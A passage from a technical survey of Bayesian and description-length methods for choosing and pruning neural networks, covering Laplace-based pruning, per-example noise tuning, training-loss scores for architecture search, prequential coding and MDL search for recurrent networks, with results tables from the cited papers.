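(curvature of the loss + prior precision) × θ².

The sum in brackets is the posterior precision from a diagonal Laplace approximation, already computed during training. Half the score estimates how much the regularised loss would rise if the weight were set to zero. In the example above, the weight of 0.48 scores 24. If the other weight has a precision of 10,000, it shrinks to 0.0005 and scores about 0.002, so pruning removes it first.

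The researchers compared this score with simpler rules, including removing the smallest weights. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and pruned it without further training:

| Weights removed | Smallest first, ordinary training | Smallest first, tuned precisions | Lowest score first, ordinary training | Lowest score first, tuned precisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.2% | 91.6% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
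| 90% | 61.6% | 89.2% | 64.1% | 90.7% |
| 95% | 32.9% | 81.8% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 16.1% | 41.8% | 17.3% | 66.3% |

How the network was trained mattered more than the pruning rule. Retraining after pruning recovered some of the accuracy the other methods lost, but they still did not match the new score combined with tuned precisions.

An ablation on a small convolutional network, LeNet, shows how much depends on having many precisions. These are its accuracies on MNIST after pruning removed 95% of its weights:

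| Training | Lowest score first | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| One tuned precision | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| One per layer | 94.7% | 39.9% |
| One per weight | 98.7% | 98.0% |

With a single precision for the whole network, tuning by marginal likelihood made the network harder to prune than ordinary training did. The benefit therefore requires separate precisions. With one precision per layer, removing the smallest weights worked poorly, probably for the same reason as MacKay's trouble with units. A weight's size is a bad guide to its importance if typical weights are smaller in one layer than in another. The curvature score corrects for such differences in scale.

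The ablation doesn't show that the marginal likelihood is the best way to set the separate precisions, because no experiment used another method to set one for each weight. The comparison with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of weights, used a single strength for the whole network. L1 did worse even though the researchers searched extensively for a good strength, but the reason could be the number of settings as much as how the researchers chose them.

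Removing individual weights leaves a network's width and depth unchanged and often saves little time on ordinary hardware, so Dhahri and colleagues also removed whole units and convolutional filters. They gave each unit its own prior setting, which lets all the weights of an unneeded unit shrink together. With further training after pruning, LeNet on Fashion-MNIST needed 10 to 20 times less computation and memory, with only a small loss of accuracy.

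This is closer to choosing an architecture, but the marginal likelihood did not determine the widths. The researchers fixed the fraction of units to remove in advance and applied it to every layer except the last. The tuned precisions only influenced which units stayed. A designer would still have to decide how small the network should be, for example by measuring accuracy after different amounts of pruning.

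Training the residual network took 84 minutes with tuned precisions and 25 minutes without. Fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on film reviews took 17.6 hours with tuned precisions and 6.4 without. The researchers limited the marginal likelihood optimisation to two steps in that test. GPT-2 kept most of its accuracy after they pruned 60% of its weights.

### Tuning the noise of each training example

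*Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues, May 2026) extends the use of separate precisions from weights to training examples. It considers models whose output is linear in the weights, though the features can be non-linear functions of the inputs. Each weight has its own prior precision, and each training example has its own noise variance. A high precision removes a feature, while a high noise variance gives an example almost no influence on the fit.

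For these models the marginal likelihood has an exact formula, with no Laplace approximation. If X holds the features, Γ the precisions and Λ the noise variances, the targets y have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance

C = Λ + XΓ⁻¹Xᵀ.

Up to constants, maximising the marginal likelihood means minimising log det C + yᵀC⁻¹y. The log determinant grows with the noise variances, which penalises explaining every example as noise.

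One way of fitting the model alternates between computing the posterior over the weights and updating the settings:

- new precision of a weight = 1 / (posterior mean² + posterior variance)
- new noise variance of an example = residual² + variance of the model's prediction there.

If the prediction's variance is small, an example 10 units from the fitted curve gets a noise variance of about 100, which reduces its influence on the fit.

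The researchers tested the method on nine tabular regression problems and reported detailed results for three of them, after corrupting 10% of the target values. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error). Ridge regression uses one weight decay for all weights, and Huber regression limits the influence of large residuals. The shared-noise figures are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

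| Method | Energy | Carbon | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.79 | 0.053 | 957 |
| Tuned weight precisions, shared noise | 2.78 | 0.050 | 955 |
| Huber regression | 2.14 | 0.015 | 654 |
| Tuned weight precisions, separate noise | 1.89 | 0.015 | 526 |

Tuning the weight precisions barely improved on ridge regression. Nearly all of the gain came from giving each example its own noise variance. Huber regression obtained much of the same gain without using the marginal likelihood, and it matched the joint method on one problem. The joint method has a clearer advantage in reducing the number of features. By an entropy-based measure, it relied on 12% to 29% of its weights, while Huber regression used all of them.

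Timans and colleagues also tried the method on the last layer of a neural network that counts people in photographs, with the other layers fixed. They corrupted some labels, then removed the training images with the highest noise variances and refitted the layer. The error stayed stable as they removed more of these images, but rose when they removed images at random. The improvements were modest, perhaps because the fixed features already made the task easy.

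The method can miss bad examples that pull the fit towards themselves. Suppose an example has a residual of 1, but would have a residual of 10 if it were left out of the fit. Its squared error when left out is 100, but the update settles at a noise variance of only 10. These tests corrupted only the targets, so they provide less evidence about how the method handles examples with unusual inputs.

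More importantly, the exact formula and update rules do not apply when all the layers of a network are trained. In a small test on a linear model, an approximation that might extend to deep networks increased the error on clean data from 3.31 to 4.05 but reduced it on contaminated data from 4.75 to 4.29. For now, the joint method can select features for a final layer, but it cannot choose the depth or width of the network that produces them.

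## Choosing architectures by how fast they train

Training already produces a loss for every batch of examples, so ranking architectures by those losses would need no Hessian. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) gave a reason to expect this to work. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities of successive items, so its negative is the area under a learning curve that plots the loss on each new item against the number of items already seen. A model that predicts well after only a few examples should therefore have a small area and a high marginal likelihood.

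### A bound from single networks

Each prediction in the sum averages over a whole posterior, whereas training produces one set of weights at a time. Jensen's inequality connects the two. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs:

log p(D) = Σ log E[p(dᵢ | w)] ≥ Σ E[log p(dᵢ | w)] = L.

Each average E is over weights w drawn from the posterior after the first i − 1 items. To estimate L, one draws a single set of weights from each posterior, records its loss on the next item, and negates the sum of the losses.

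Bayes' rule gives the size of the gap. The probability p(dᵢ | w) equals the model's averaged prediction for dᵢ, multiplied by the ratio of the new posterior to the old one at w. Taking logs and averaging over the old posterior gives

log p(D) − L = Σ KL(posterior before item i ‖ posterior after item i).

The bound L is tight only if no item changes the posterior, so it penalizes models that learn a lot. The fair-coin model has nothing to learn, so ten tosses still take 10 bits. If eight of the tosses are heads, L gives 10.8 bits instead of 8.95 for the model with unknown bias, which reverses the ranking of the two models. In linear regression with many examples, the bound roughly doubles the penalty for each well-determined weight, because the loss includes the scatter of the sampled weights as well as the error in their mean.

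Drawing k sets of weights at each step and averaging their probabilities before taking the log shrinks the gap as k grows, but takes k times as much training.

### Linear models and infinitely wide networks

For linear models, gradient descent can produce the posterior samples. The procedure draws starting weights from the prior, adds noise to the targets, and minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The final weights are an exact sample from the posterior. Repeating this after each new item, and recording the loss on the next item before training on it, gives an estimate of L that uses only losses computed during training. The same holds for infinitely wide networks with a suitable training procedure, because they behave like linear models.

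Lyle and colleagues tested the estimates on three choices between linear models. In the first, 15 features were noisy copies of the target and the next 15 were pure noise. Each model used the first k features, with k from 5 to 30. The marginal likelihood and all the estimates selected the model with k = 15. They also selected the same prior variance in the second choice, and the same frequency for the features used to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the third. For infinitely wide networks on MNIST, L was higher for a convolutional architecture than for a fully connected one.

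### Where the analogy begins

The proofs do not cover ordinary networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, but Lyle and colleagues conjecture that the results extend to them. They argue that a good update from one batch should also lower the loss on other batches, much as a good Bayesian update improves the prediction of the next item.

Weights partway through an ordinary training run are not posterior samples, because training moves to the next batch long before it has converged on the data so far. A larger difference appears in the second epoch, when training starts to repeat examples. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and random labels. In the first epoch, no network can have an expected average loss below 2.3 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly. In later epochs, a large network can memorise the labels, so its training loss falls even though its predictions on new examples do not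 improve. Unlike the marginal likelihood, a sum of losses over several epochs can therefore favour networks that memorise.

In a small first test on ordinary networks, Lyle and colleagues trained several fully connected and convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and found a strong correlation between the sum of training losses and the test loss, averaged over ten runs. They also trained a linear layer to combine the networks' outputs, and it gave more weight to networks with lower test loss. They had proved a similar result for linear models, assuming that the models' errors are independent.

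### Ranking candidates after a few epochs

Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, turned the idea into a practical score. Architecture search means automatically looking for a good network among a large set of candidates, the search space. Their basic score averages the training loss over the batches of each epoch, then sums these averages over the epochs so far. A second version keeps only the last E epochs, and a third gives an epoch that ended s epochs ago a weight of γˢ. Lower scores are better. They compared the resulting rankings with test accuracy after full training:

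| Search space | Networks | Images | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | 6,466 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet16-120 | 200 epochs |
| DARTS | 5,000 | CIFAR-10 | 100 epochs |
| ResNet and ResNeXt | 50,000 | CIFAR-10 | 100 epochs |
| Randomly wired networks | 552 | Flowers102 | 250 epochs |

In all of these spaces, the second and third versions ranked the networks better than validation accuracy at the same epoch did, for up to half of the full training time. On the randomly wired networks, the researchers also compared 69 settings of the program that generates the wiring. After 10 of 250 epochs, the rank correlation between the third version of the score and final accuracy was 0.85. Early validation accuracy had a lower correlation at every budget tested.

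Stopping after 10 of 200 epochs cuts the training per candidate by 95%. Validation accuracy after 10 epochs saves just as much, so the new score can improve on it only by ranking candidates better. On NAS-Bench-201, evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation found good networks sooner with the new score than with validation accuracy after 10 or 200 epochs. With random search, the new score was only slightly better than validation accuracy after 10 epochs.

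Validation loss did worse than training loss, again because of overconfidence. Three networks trained on CIFAR-100 had validation accuracies of 70%, 67% and 64%, and average training losses of 0.05, 0.31 and 0.69 over the last ten epochs. The most accurate network had the highest validation loss.

It is less clear that training speed explains the good rankings. For the second version, the best choice was always E = 1, which is the average training loss over the latest epoch. This average leaves out the early part of the learning curve, as the conditional marginal likelihood does, but it is computed on examples the network has already trained on. The third version, which is almost a plain sum of the losses at the recommended γ of 0.999, did better when there were very few epochs, so early losses do seem to hold some information.

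Ru and colleagues note that a single batch's loss ranks networks less well than the sum, and take this as support for the training-speed explanation. But averaging over many batches also removes noise. Their experiments with a supernetwork, one large network whose weights all the candidates inherit, allow a partial check. Each candidate trained for another 100 batches before scoring, and the table gives rank correlations with the accuracy of the same architectures trained from scratch:

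| Search space and supernetwork method | Sum of training losses | Sum of validation losses | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| NAS-Bench-201, FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| NAS-Bench-201, MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DARTS, RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Summing validation losses worked as well as summing training losses in two of the four cases, so much of the gain there seems to come from the summing. In the other two, summing training losses worked clearly better.

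Ru and colleagues acknowledge that the score stops separating networks once their training losses approach zero, and that validation accuracy ranks them better towards the end of training. They suggest fully training about ten candidates, finding the earliest epoch at which any of them reaches a training loss below 0.1, and stopping the remaining candidates slightly before that epoch. Early in training, few candidates have memorised the data, so a low loss mostly reflects patterns that also hold for new examples. This helps explain why a form of training error can work here although it cannot choose a network's size.

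### Later comparisons

*How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) compared 31 ways of predicting a network's final performance. Ru co-wrote it, so the comparison was not fully independent. The sum of recent training losses was consistently best when there was time to train each candidate partially but not to train a set of networks fully beforehand. With only seconds per candidate, scores computed from an untrained network did better on NAS-Bench-201, but none of the six tested worked well on DARTS. Combining a training-loss score, an untrained score and a description of the architecture in one predictor raised the rank correlation by up to 30% over the next-best method.

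Training every candidate for even a few epochs takes a lot of computation when the search space is large. For the 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, 10 epochs each takes as much as 323 full training runs. *RiPPLE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a few hundred networks briefly and uses their early training losses to predict the ranking of the rest. With the equivalent of 127 full runs, it reached a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85 on NAS-Bench-201, which means it put about 92% of pairs of networks in the right order.

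Scores that need no training have also improved. *InTrain* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of about 0.86 on NAS-Bench-201 from a single such score. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same group as *RiPPLE*, combines five such scores and reaches 0.927. Correcting the combined score with short training runs on about 6% of the networks raises the correlation only to 0.946. This correction helps more in a space where networks differ only in width. There the combined score alone did no better than counting weights, and correcting it raised the correlation to 0.894. The correction uses validation curves, so it does not depend on the link between training loss and marginal likelihood.

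### Faster learning with a lower marginal likelihood

Lyle and colleagues define training speed as the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior, and write that faster models will have a higher marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues showed that this is not generally true. Their counterexample compares two of the priors discussed earlier for the unknown mean of a Gaussian, the wide one centred on 0 (here with σ = 10) and the narrow one wrongly centred on 2. The true mean is 1. The expected loss on each successive item, in nats, is:

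| Item | Wide prior | Narrow, misplaced prior |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.24 | 1.89 |
| Second | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| Third | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| Fourth | 1.56 | 1.75 |
| Fifth | 1.53 | 1.71 |
| Total | 9.71 | 8.97 |

The model with the wide prior learns faster. Its loss falls below 1.6 nats at the fourth item, while the other model takes until the eleventh. But the wide-prior model's first prediction is so poor that its marginal likelihood is still lower after five items.

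The claim holds only if the models start from about the same loss, unless "speed" means the area under the curve. The claim is then true by definition, but a low starting loss matters as much as fast improvement. Arbel and colleagues agree that the criticism of the term "training speed" is justified. The objection is weaker for the practical score, because newly initialised classifiers usually give every class a similar probability and so start from similar losses. Both scores can still fail when one network has the lower loss early in training and another has it later.

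Lotfi and colleagues found such reversals in a CIFAR-10 experiment with six architectures. In their main text, they report that DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet led on small samples but fell behind ResNet-18 and VGG19 on larger ones. In their appendix, they swap DenseNet121 and VGG19, so the two accounts agree only on GoogLeNet and ResNet-18. They trained each network for hundreds of epochs at every sample size, so the experiment measures how much a network learns from limited data, not how quickly its training loss falls.

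### When learning curves cross

Learning curves are likely to cross in the situation Kirsch described, where the model with the better prior is also the more misspecified one. To estimate roughly where they cross, suppose a model's expected loss after n examples is a + d/(2n), where a is the lowest loss it can reach and d is its number of well-determined parameters. If a flexible model has 100 more such parameters than a simple one and can reach a loss 0.01 nats lower, it predicts better after 5,000 examples. But the area under its curve includes its worse early predictions, which add about 50 log n nats relative to the simple model. Its lower final loss makes up for these only after about 55,000 examples, so between 5,000 and 55,000 examples the simple model has the smaller area even though it predicts worse.

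Learning curves cross often enough to affect which candidate is selected. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review, cites as perhaps the most convincing evidence of crossing a study in which the curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested successive halving, which repeatedly discards the worst candidates and gives the rest more data. The method almost always selected the best or second-best of five learning algorithms whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often among five whose curves crossed frequently.

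Curves plotted against training time can also cross because a lower learning rate or stronger regularisation can slow the fall in training loss and still give better final accuracy. Ru and colleagues used the same training settings for all candidates, so their results do not show that the score can rank networks trained with different settings.

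## Measuring the description length of trained networks

The area under a learning curve is also the length of a message that encodes the labels, provided each loss is measured on an item the network has not yet trained on. This can explain how a network compresses labels even when its weights take more bits to send than the labels themselves. Without a model, each of the 60,000 MNIST training labels takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, or 199 kilobits in all, while a network with a million weights takes 32,000 kilobits at 32 bits per weight. Yet such networks predict new digits almost perfectly, so the labels should take far fewer than 199 kilobits to send.

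Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several codes for sending the labels to a receiver who already has the images. The lengths below are in kilobits and include the cost of the model:

| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
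| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The figures marked "over" don't include the bits needed to send the labels once the receiver has the weights. Even without those bits, sending the weights of an accurate network takes more bits than sending the raw labels, even after pruning and rounding the weights.

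The random-subspace code does better. Sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate a starting point and a few directions in weight space, and the sender trains and transmits only the coordinates along those directions. A small convolutional network needs 290 coordinates, which take up 9.3 kilobits, to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. If the network gave its predicted class a probability of 0.9 and divided the rest equally among the other classes, encoding the labels would take another 47 kilobits.

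### Sending noisy weights

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposed a way to send a network's weights in fewer bits. Many weights can change slightly without much effect on the predictions, so sending them precisely wastes bits. The paper represents each weight by a Gaussian distribution Q, which is wider when the network tolerates more noise in that weight. The sender and receiver share a prior P.

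The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from Q, and transmits it with a code based on P. After receiving all the weights and labels, the receiver can repeat the training to reconstruct Q and recover the random bits. Those bits could have carried another message, so the scheme subtracts their number from the description length. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this "bits-back" argument to a 1990 proposal by Wallace.

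The average net code length is KL(Q ‖ P). If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, sending a weight to the nearest 0.001 takes 11.5 bits on average. The receiver recovers 8.7 of these, leaving a net length of 2.8 bits. Finer rounding increases the bits sent and the bits recovered by the same amount, so the net length stays the same. A weight whose Q equals P takes zero net bits on average.

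The variational code length is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels plus the number needed to encode the weights. It equals the negative evidence lower bound, measured in bits. Hinton and van Camp argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training outputs.

Blier and Ollivier found that this code correctly detects random labels. A network that could memorise them under ordinary training stored no information in its weights when it minimised the variational length, and the total settled at the cost of the raw labels. But on real labels the code was surprisingly long, considering that training minimised it directly. (For MNIST, the paper also gives 22.2 kilobits and 98.2% accuracy in another place.)

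They suggest three possible causes. The optimisation may have stopped short of the best Q, independent Gaussians may approximate the true posterior poorly, or the exact Bayesian code may itself be long. They doubt that the prior was the main problem, because Gaussian priors of various widths gave similar results. The experiments don't show which cause matters most.

### Sending labels while both sides learn

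The prequential code avoids sending weights at all. For MNIST, it works as follows:

1. Sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. The sender transmits the first 8 labels without a model, which takes 26.6 bits.
3. Both train the same network on those 8 examples. The shared seed ensures that they get identical weights.
4. The sender encodes labels 9 to 16 using the network's probabilities. A correct label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes 0.014 bits.
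5. The receiver decodes these labels. Both then retrain the network from scratch on all 16 examples, and the sender encodes the next 16 labels.

The number of training examples keeps doubling until it reaches 32,768. The network trained on those encodes the remaining 27,232 labels.

The total is 4.10 kilobits, about 1/49 of the raw length. This is 0.068 bits per label, the code length of a correct label to which the network assigns a probability of 95%. The network had eight convolutional layers and, if its filters were the usual 3 × 3 pixels, more than a million weights. The number of weights doesn't directly add to the message length, and matters only if a larger network makes worse predictions from the labels sent so far.

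Memorising labels doesn't shorten the code, because the sender encodes each label before the sender or receiver trains on it. If networks are ranked by training speed instead, memorisation can improve a network's rank once training repeats examples.

### Which networks had the shortest codes

The two codes led to very different choices of architecture. Networks with the shortest variational codes were smaller than cross-validation would have selected, and their accuracy was low, partly because predictions used weights drawn at random from Q instead of their means. On MNIST, the prequential code was shortest for the deep convolutional network, ahead of a fully connected one. On CIFAR-10, it was shortest for a VGG-style network (a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers), ahead of a fully connected network, a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units and a small convolutional network.

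Blier and Ollivier also coded the CIFAR-10 labels with the same VGG architecture trained without batch normalisation or randomly altered images. The code was longer, so a prequential length measures an architecture together with its training procedure. (Batch normalisation also alters the network's computation, so this comparison doesn't isolate training perfectly.)

Early predictions add a lot to the total, as they do in the marginal likelihood. The better-trained VGG network needed about 1,000 labels before it predicted better than guessing, and about 5,000 before its message was shorter than the raw labels. Letting the sender choose the best of several models for each block reduced the CIFAR-10 message from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Using only the VGG network, but choosing whether to train it for fewer than ten epochs before each block, reduced the message to 34.9 kilobits. So nearly a quarter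 of the original message came from training too long on small samples, which has little to do with how well the network predicts after 50,000 images.

### Coding without repeated retraining

Retraining after every label on MNIST would take as much computation as about 30,000 full training runs, assuming the same number of epochs each time. Making each block twice as long as the last reduces this to little more than one full run, but the network that predicts the final labels in a block has then been trained on only half the available examples. Making each block 15% longer than the last would reduce this problem, but would take as much computation as about seven full runs.

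Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, instead kept training a single network. For each new batch, they recorded the loss, adjusted the network's confidence with one gradient step, and then trained on the batch. They also replayed old batches so the network didn't forget them.

Random access to a large dataset on disk is slow, so they used 25 to 100 "replay streams", each reading the data in order from an earlier position. At step t, each stream jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which makes all earlier examples about equally likely to be replayed. The network takes a training step on one batch from each stream before moving to the next new batch. Total computation is therefore similar to ordinary training for as many epochs as there are streams.

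This method gave the shortest codes over a wide range of computing budgets. With the network that Blier and Ollivier had used, the MNIST code fell from 2,800 to 2,100 nats (about 3.0 kilobits). For a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the code fell from an earlier 3.32 million nats to 2.21 million.

Retraining from scratch still did better on CIFAR-100 when computation was plentiful. Bornschein and colleagues suspect the cause is warm-starting, a known problem in which a network trained first on part of the data generalises less well than one trained on all of it from the start.

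### Comparing architectures by code length

They searched over training settings for each architecture and reported the shortest code. They also ran the same search with ordinary training. In the table, VGG++ is a VGG network with batch normalisation and rescaled weights, and DeiT-S is a transformer for images.

| Images | Network | Code length (nats) | Test error after coding | Test error after ordinary training |
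|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG++ | 22,100 | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 22,900 | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 87,000 | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG++ | 93,700 | 32.0% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 1.97 million | 28.2% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2.21 million | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 2.35 million | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG++ | 2.55 million | 36.8% | – |
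| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 2.73 million | 31.7% | 28.1% |

The code ranked the three ImageNet residual networks correctly. The deepest one predicted better than the other two from the start of the sequence. On CIFAR-100, narrowing VGG++ made its predictions worse throughout. These results contradict the idea that larger networks necessarily predict worse when data are scarce.

Ranking by code length fails most clearly for DeiT-S. It had the longest code and so would rank last, but after ordinary training it made fewer errors than ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. On the two CIFAR datasets, the networks' errors after ordinary training are too similar to test the ranking.

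Training settings also affected the ranking, so a fair comparison of architectures depends on how well each one is tuned. Tuning ResNet-50 by hand shortened its code to 1.93 million nats, slightly less than ResNet-101's. On CIFAR-10, three refinements to the training and weights of VGG++ together shortened its code by 9,000 nats, more than ten times the difference between VGG++ and the Wide ResNet.

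Code length can also distinguish models that perform about equally well on held-out data. Bornschein and colleagues put three MNIST digits into the red, green and blue channels of each image and used the red digit as the label. After 100,000 examples, networks that received only the red channel performed about as well on held-out images as networks that received all three. The code was about 300 nats shorter with the red channel alone, and most of that difference came from the first 2,000 examples. Comparing code lengths helps identify which inputs matter, but choosing between these models by code length makes little difference to predictions once the networks are fully trained.

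### Does a short code mean a simple network?

After decoding a prequential message, the receiver has both the labels and the trained network. Blier and Ollivier therefore interpreted the code length, minus the final network's loss on the same labels, as the information that the weights contain about the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this difference to estimate how much structure a dataset contains, but calls the argument heuristic and develops a more rigorous code as well. The interpretation is hard to justify rigorously because every bit of the message encodes a label, so no separate part describes the weights.

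The estimate also depends on what sender and receiver already share. If both start with a network already trained on the same task, the labels take few bits and the difference is almost zero, even though the network is as complicated as before. A network is "simple" in this sense if a particular training procedure reaches it after few examples.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, adopt this definition and show that simple solutions can be the wrong ones. They trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, and coloured the digits so that colour also partly predicted the label. With few examples, the networks relied on colour, which is quicker to learn than shape but fails when the link between colour and label changes. Across variations of the task, the dataset sizes at which networks switched between features had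 a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes predicted from code lengths.

### Two ways to subtract the final loss

Two papers from 2026 make the idea precise, with different subtractions for n training labels:

regret = prequential code length − n × final training loss

excess description length = prequential code length − n × final test loss.

Regret and excess description length can differ widely when labels are random. If a network memorises 60,000 random MNIST labels, its final training loss is near zero, so its regret is at least about 199 kilobits. If its predictions for new images stay close to uniform, its excess description length is about zero, because it has learned nothing that applies to them. If it becomes confidently wrong about new images, the excess can be negative.

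Yang, Shi and colleagues proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) that expected regret is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. The true distribution could produce many labellings of the same training images. Training with a fixed random seed turns each labelling into a set of weights, so the distribution over labellings gives a probability distribution T over weights. The description length of the actual weights is −log T, which is short if many plausible labellings lead to the same weights.

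The theorem assumes that the trained network assigns the actual labels at least as much probability as an observer would if they knew the images, the final weights, the training procedure and the true label distribution. The assumption can fail if the network underfits or if the weights almost determine the labels used to train them, and nobody can check it directly for a deep network.

This description length is also much narrower than the everyday idea of a network's simplicity. With a fixed seed, the images and labels determine the weights, so uncertainty about the weights cannot exceed uncertainty about the labels. If each image had only one possible label, the description length would be zero for every network, even one that computes a very complicated function.

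Yang and colleagues turned the result into a bound on test error for a random division of a fixed pool of examples into training and test sets. The bound is vacuous because its penalty includes the bits needed to specify the division, about 39,000 for 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Suppose a network misclassifies exactly 10,000 of the 60,000 images. The chance that a random division puts all of them in the test set is about 2^−39,000, so a bound with a 39,000-bit penalty cannot rule this out. It allows 100% test error even if the regret is zero.

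Their experiments are more encouraging. Across residual networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss). The analysis left out networks with training accuracy below 85%. The runs covered only three depths of one architecture and otherwise varied the weight decay, batch size, random seed and training subset, so they provide little evidence about choosing between architectures.

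The definition of excess description length helps explain the correlation. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, introduced it in January to measure what fine-tuning adds to a language model. They proved that it is non-negative on average if no training step increases the expected loss on new data. Subtracting one definition from the other gives

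regret / n = generalisation gap + excess description length / n.

Regret therefore contains the gap it is meant to predict, so some correlation between them is unsurprising. Under the same assumption, average regret per label is at least the average gap. Adding the training loss to both sides shows that the expected test loss is at most the expected code length per label. This bound on generalisation is useful, but it means only that a network predicts at least as well after training as it did on average during training.

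A shorter code doesn't guarantee a lower test loss, because the excess of code length per image over final test loss differs between architectures. In the ImageNet results of Bornschein and colleagues, this excess is about 0.34 nats for ResNet-101, 0.36 for VGG++ and 0.73 for DeiT-S. A low excess doesn't indicate a good network, since VGG++ has the highest test error of the five networks. DeiT-S has a longer code than VGG++ but a lower test loss (1.40 nats compared with 1.63), because more of its code length comes from poor predictions earlier in training.

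## Searching for small recurrent networks by description length

A two-part message describes a network and then the data, so every unit and connection can add to its length. Minimising that length chooses the architecture and the weights together. Nur Lan, Michal Geyer, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tried this in 2021 with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next.

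Most of their tasks were artificial languages, because the right answer is then known for strings of any length. In the language aⁿbⁿ, every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. The network reads a string and predicts each next symbol. The number of a's is unpredictable, but the rest of the string is fixed after the first b, so the network has to count the a's to predict it correctly at every length.

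### Writing a network in bits

To rebuild a free-form recurrent network, the receiver needs the number of units, each unit's activation function (which turns its summed input into an output), the list of connections and their weights. The message must also specify whether each connection acts within a time step or carries a value to the next one. If the sender and receiver share a list of activation functions, a few bits are enough to identify one.

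The weights are fractions. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) explains how they are encoded, using the same code as the 2021 work. An integer is written as a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 2, which is 10 in binary, becomes 11010, and 5 becomes 1110101. An integer with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits. A weight has a sign bit, a numerator and a denominator, so 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

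This measure of simplicity differs from the size of a weight, which is what L1 regularisation and ordinary weight decay (L2 regularisation, which adds up the squared weights) penalise. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, give the example of 1/10 and 0.02234. The second number is smaller, but the first is simpler:

| Weight | As a fraction | Code length | L2 penalty |
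|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/1 | 7 bits | 0 |
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 bits | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 bits | 0.01 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 bits | 16,129 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 bits | 0.0005 |

The 2024 paper includes a network small enough for a reader to add up its description length by hand. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent design whose units, called gates, control how much of the memory to keep, change and output. Lan and colleagues set the weights themselves so that one memory value rises by 1 at each a and falls by 1 at each b. The LSTM cell has three memory values and 96 weights and biases. Of these 96, 80 are zero (560 bits), 13 are 127 or −127 (247 bits) and three are 254 (63 bits). The total is 870 bits, plus 5 to send the number of memory values, not counting the output layer.

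Almost two-thirds of those bits describe connections that the network doesn't use, which a free-form network can leave out. A single unit can count by adding 1 to its previous value for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. Its three weights take 21 bits in total. Even if naming the units at the two ends took another 20 bits per connection, the counter would take only about 80 bits, not including the outputs the network would still need.

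### Searching without a gradient

Gradient descent can't minimise this code length. A weight of 1/2 takes 9 bits, while 0.501, or 501/1,000, takes 41. The length jumps up and down with every small change in a weight, so its slope at a point is no guide to which way to move. Adding or removing a unit is also a discrete change.

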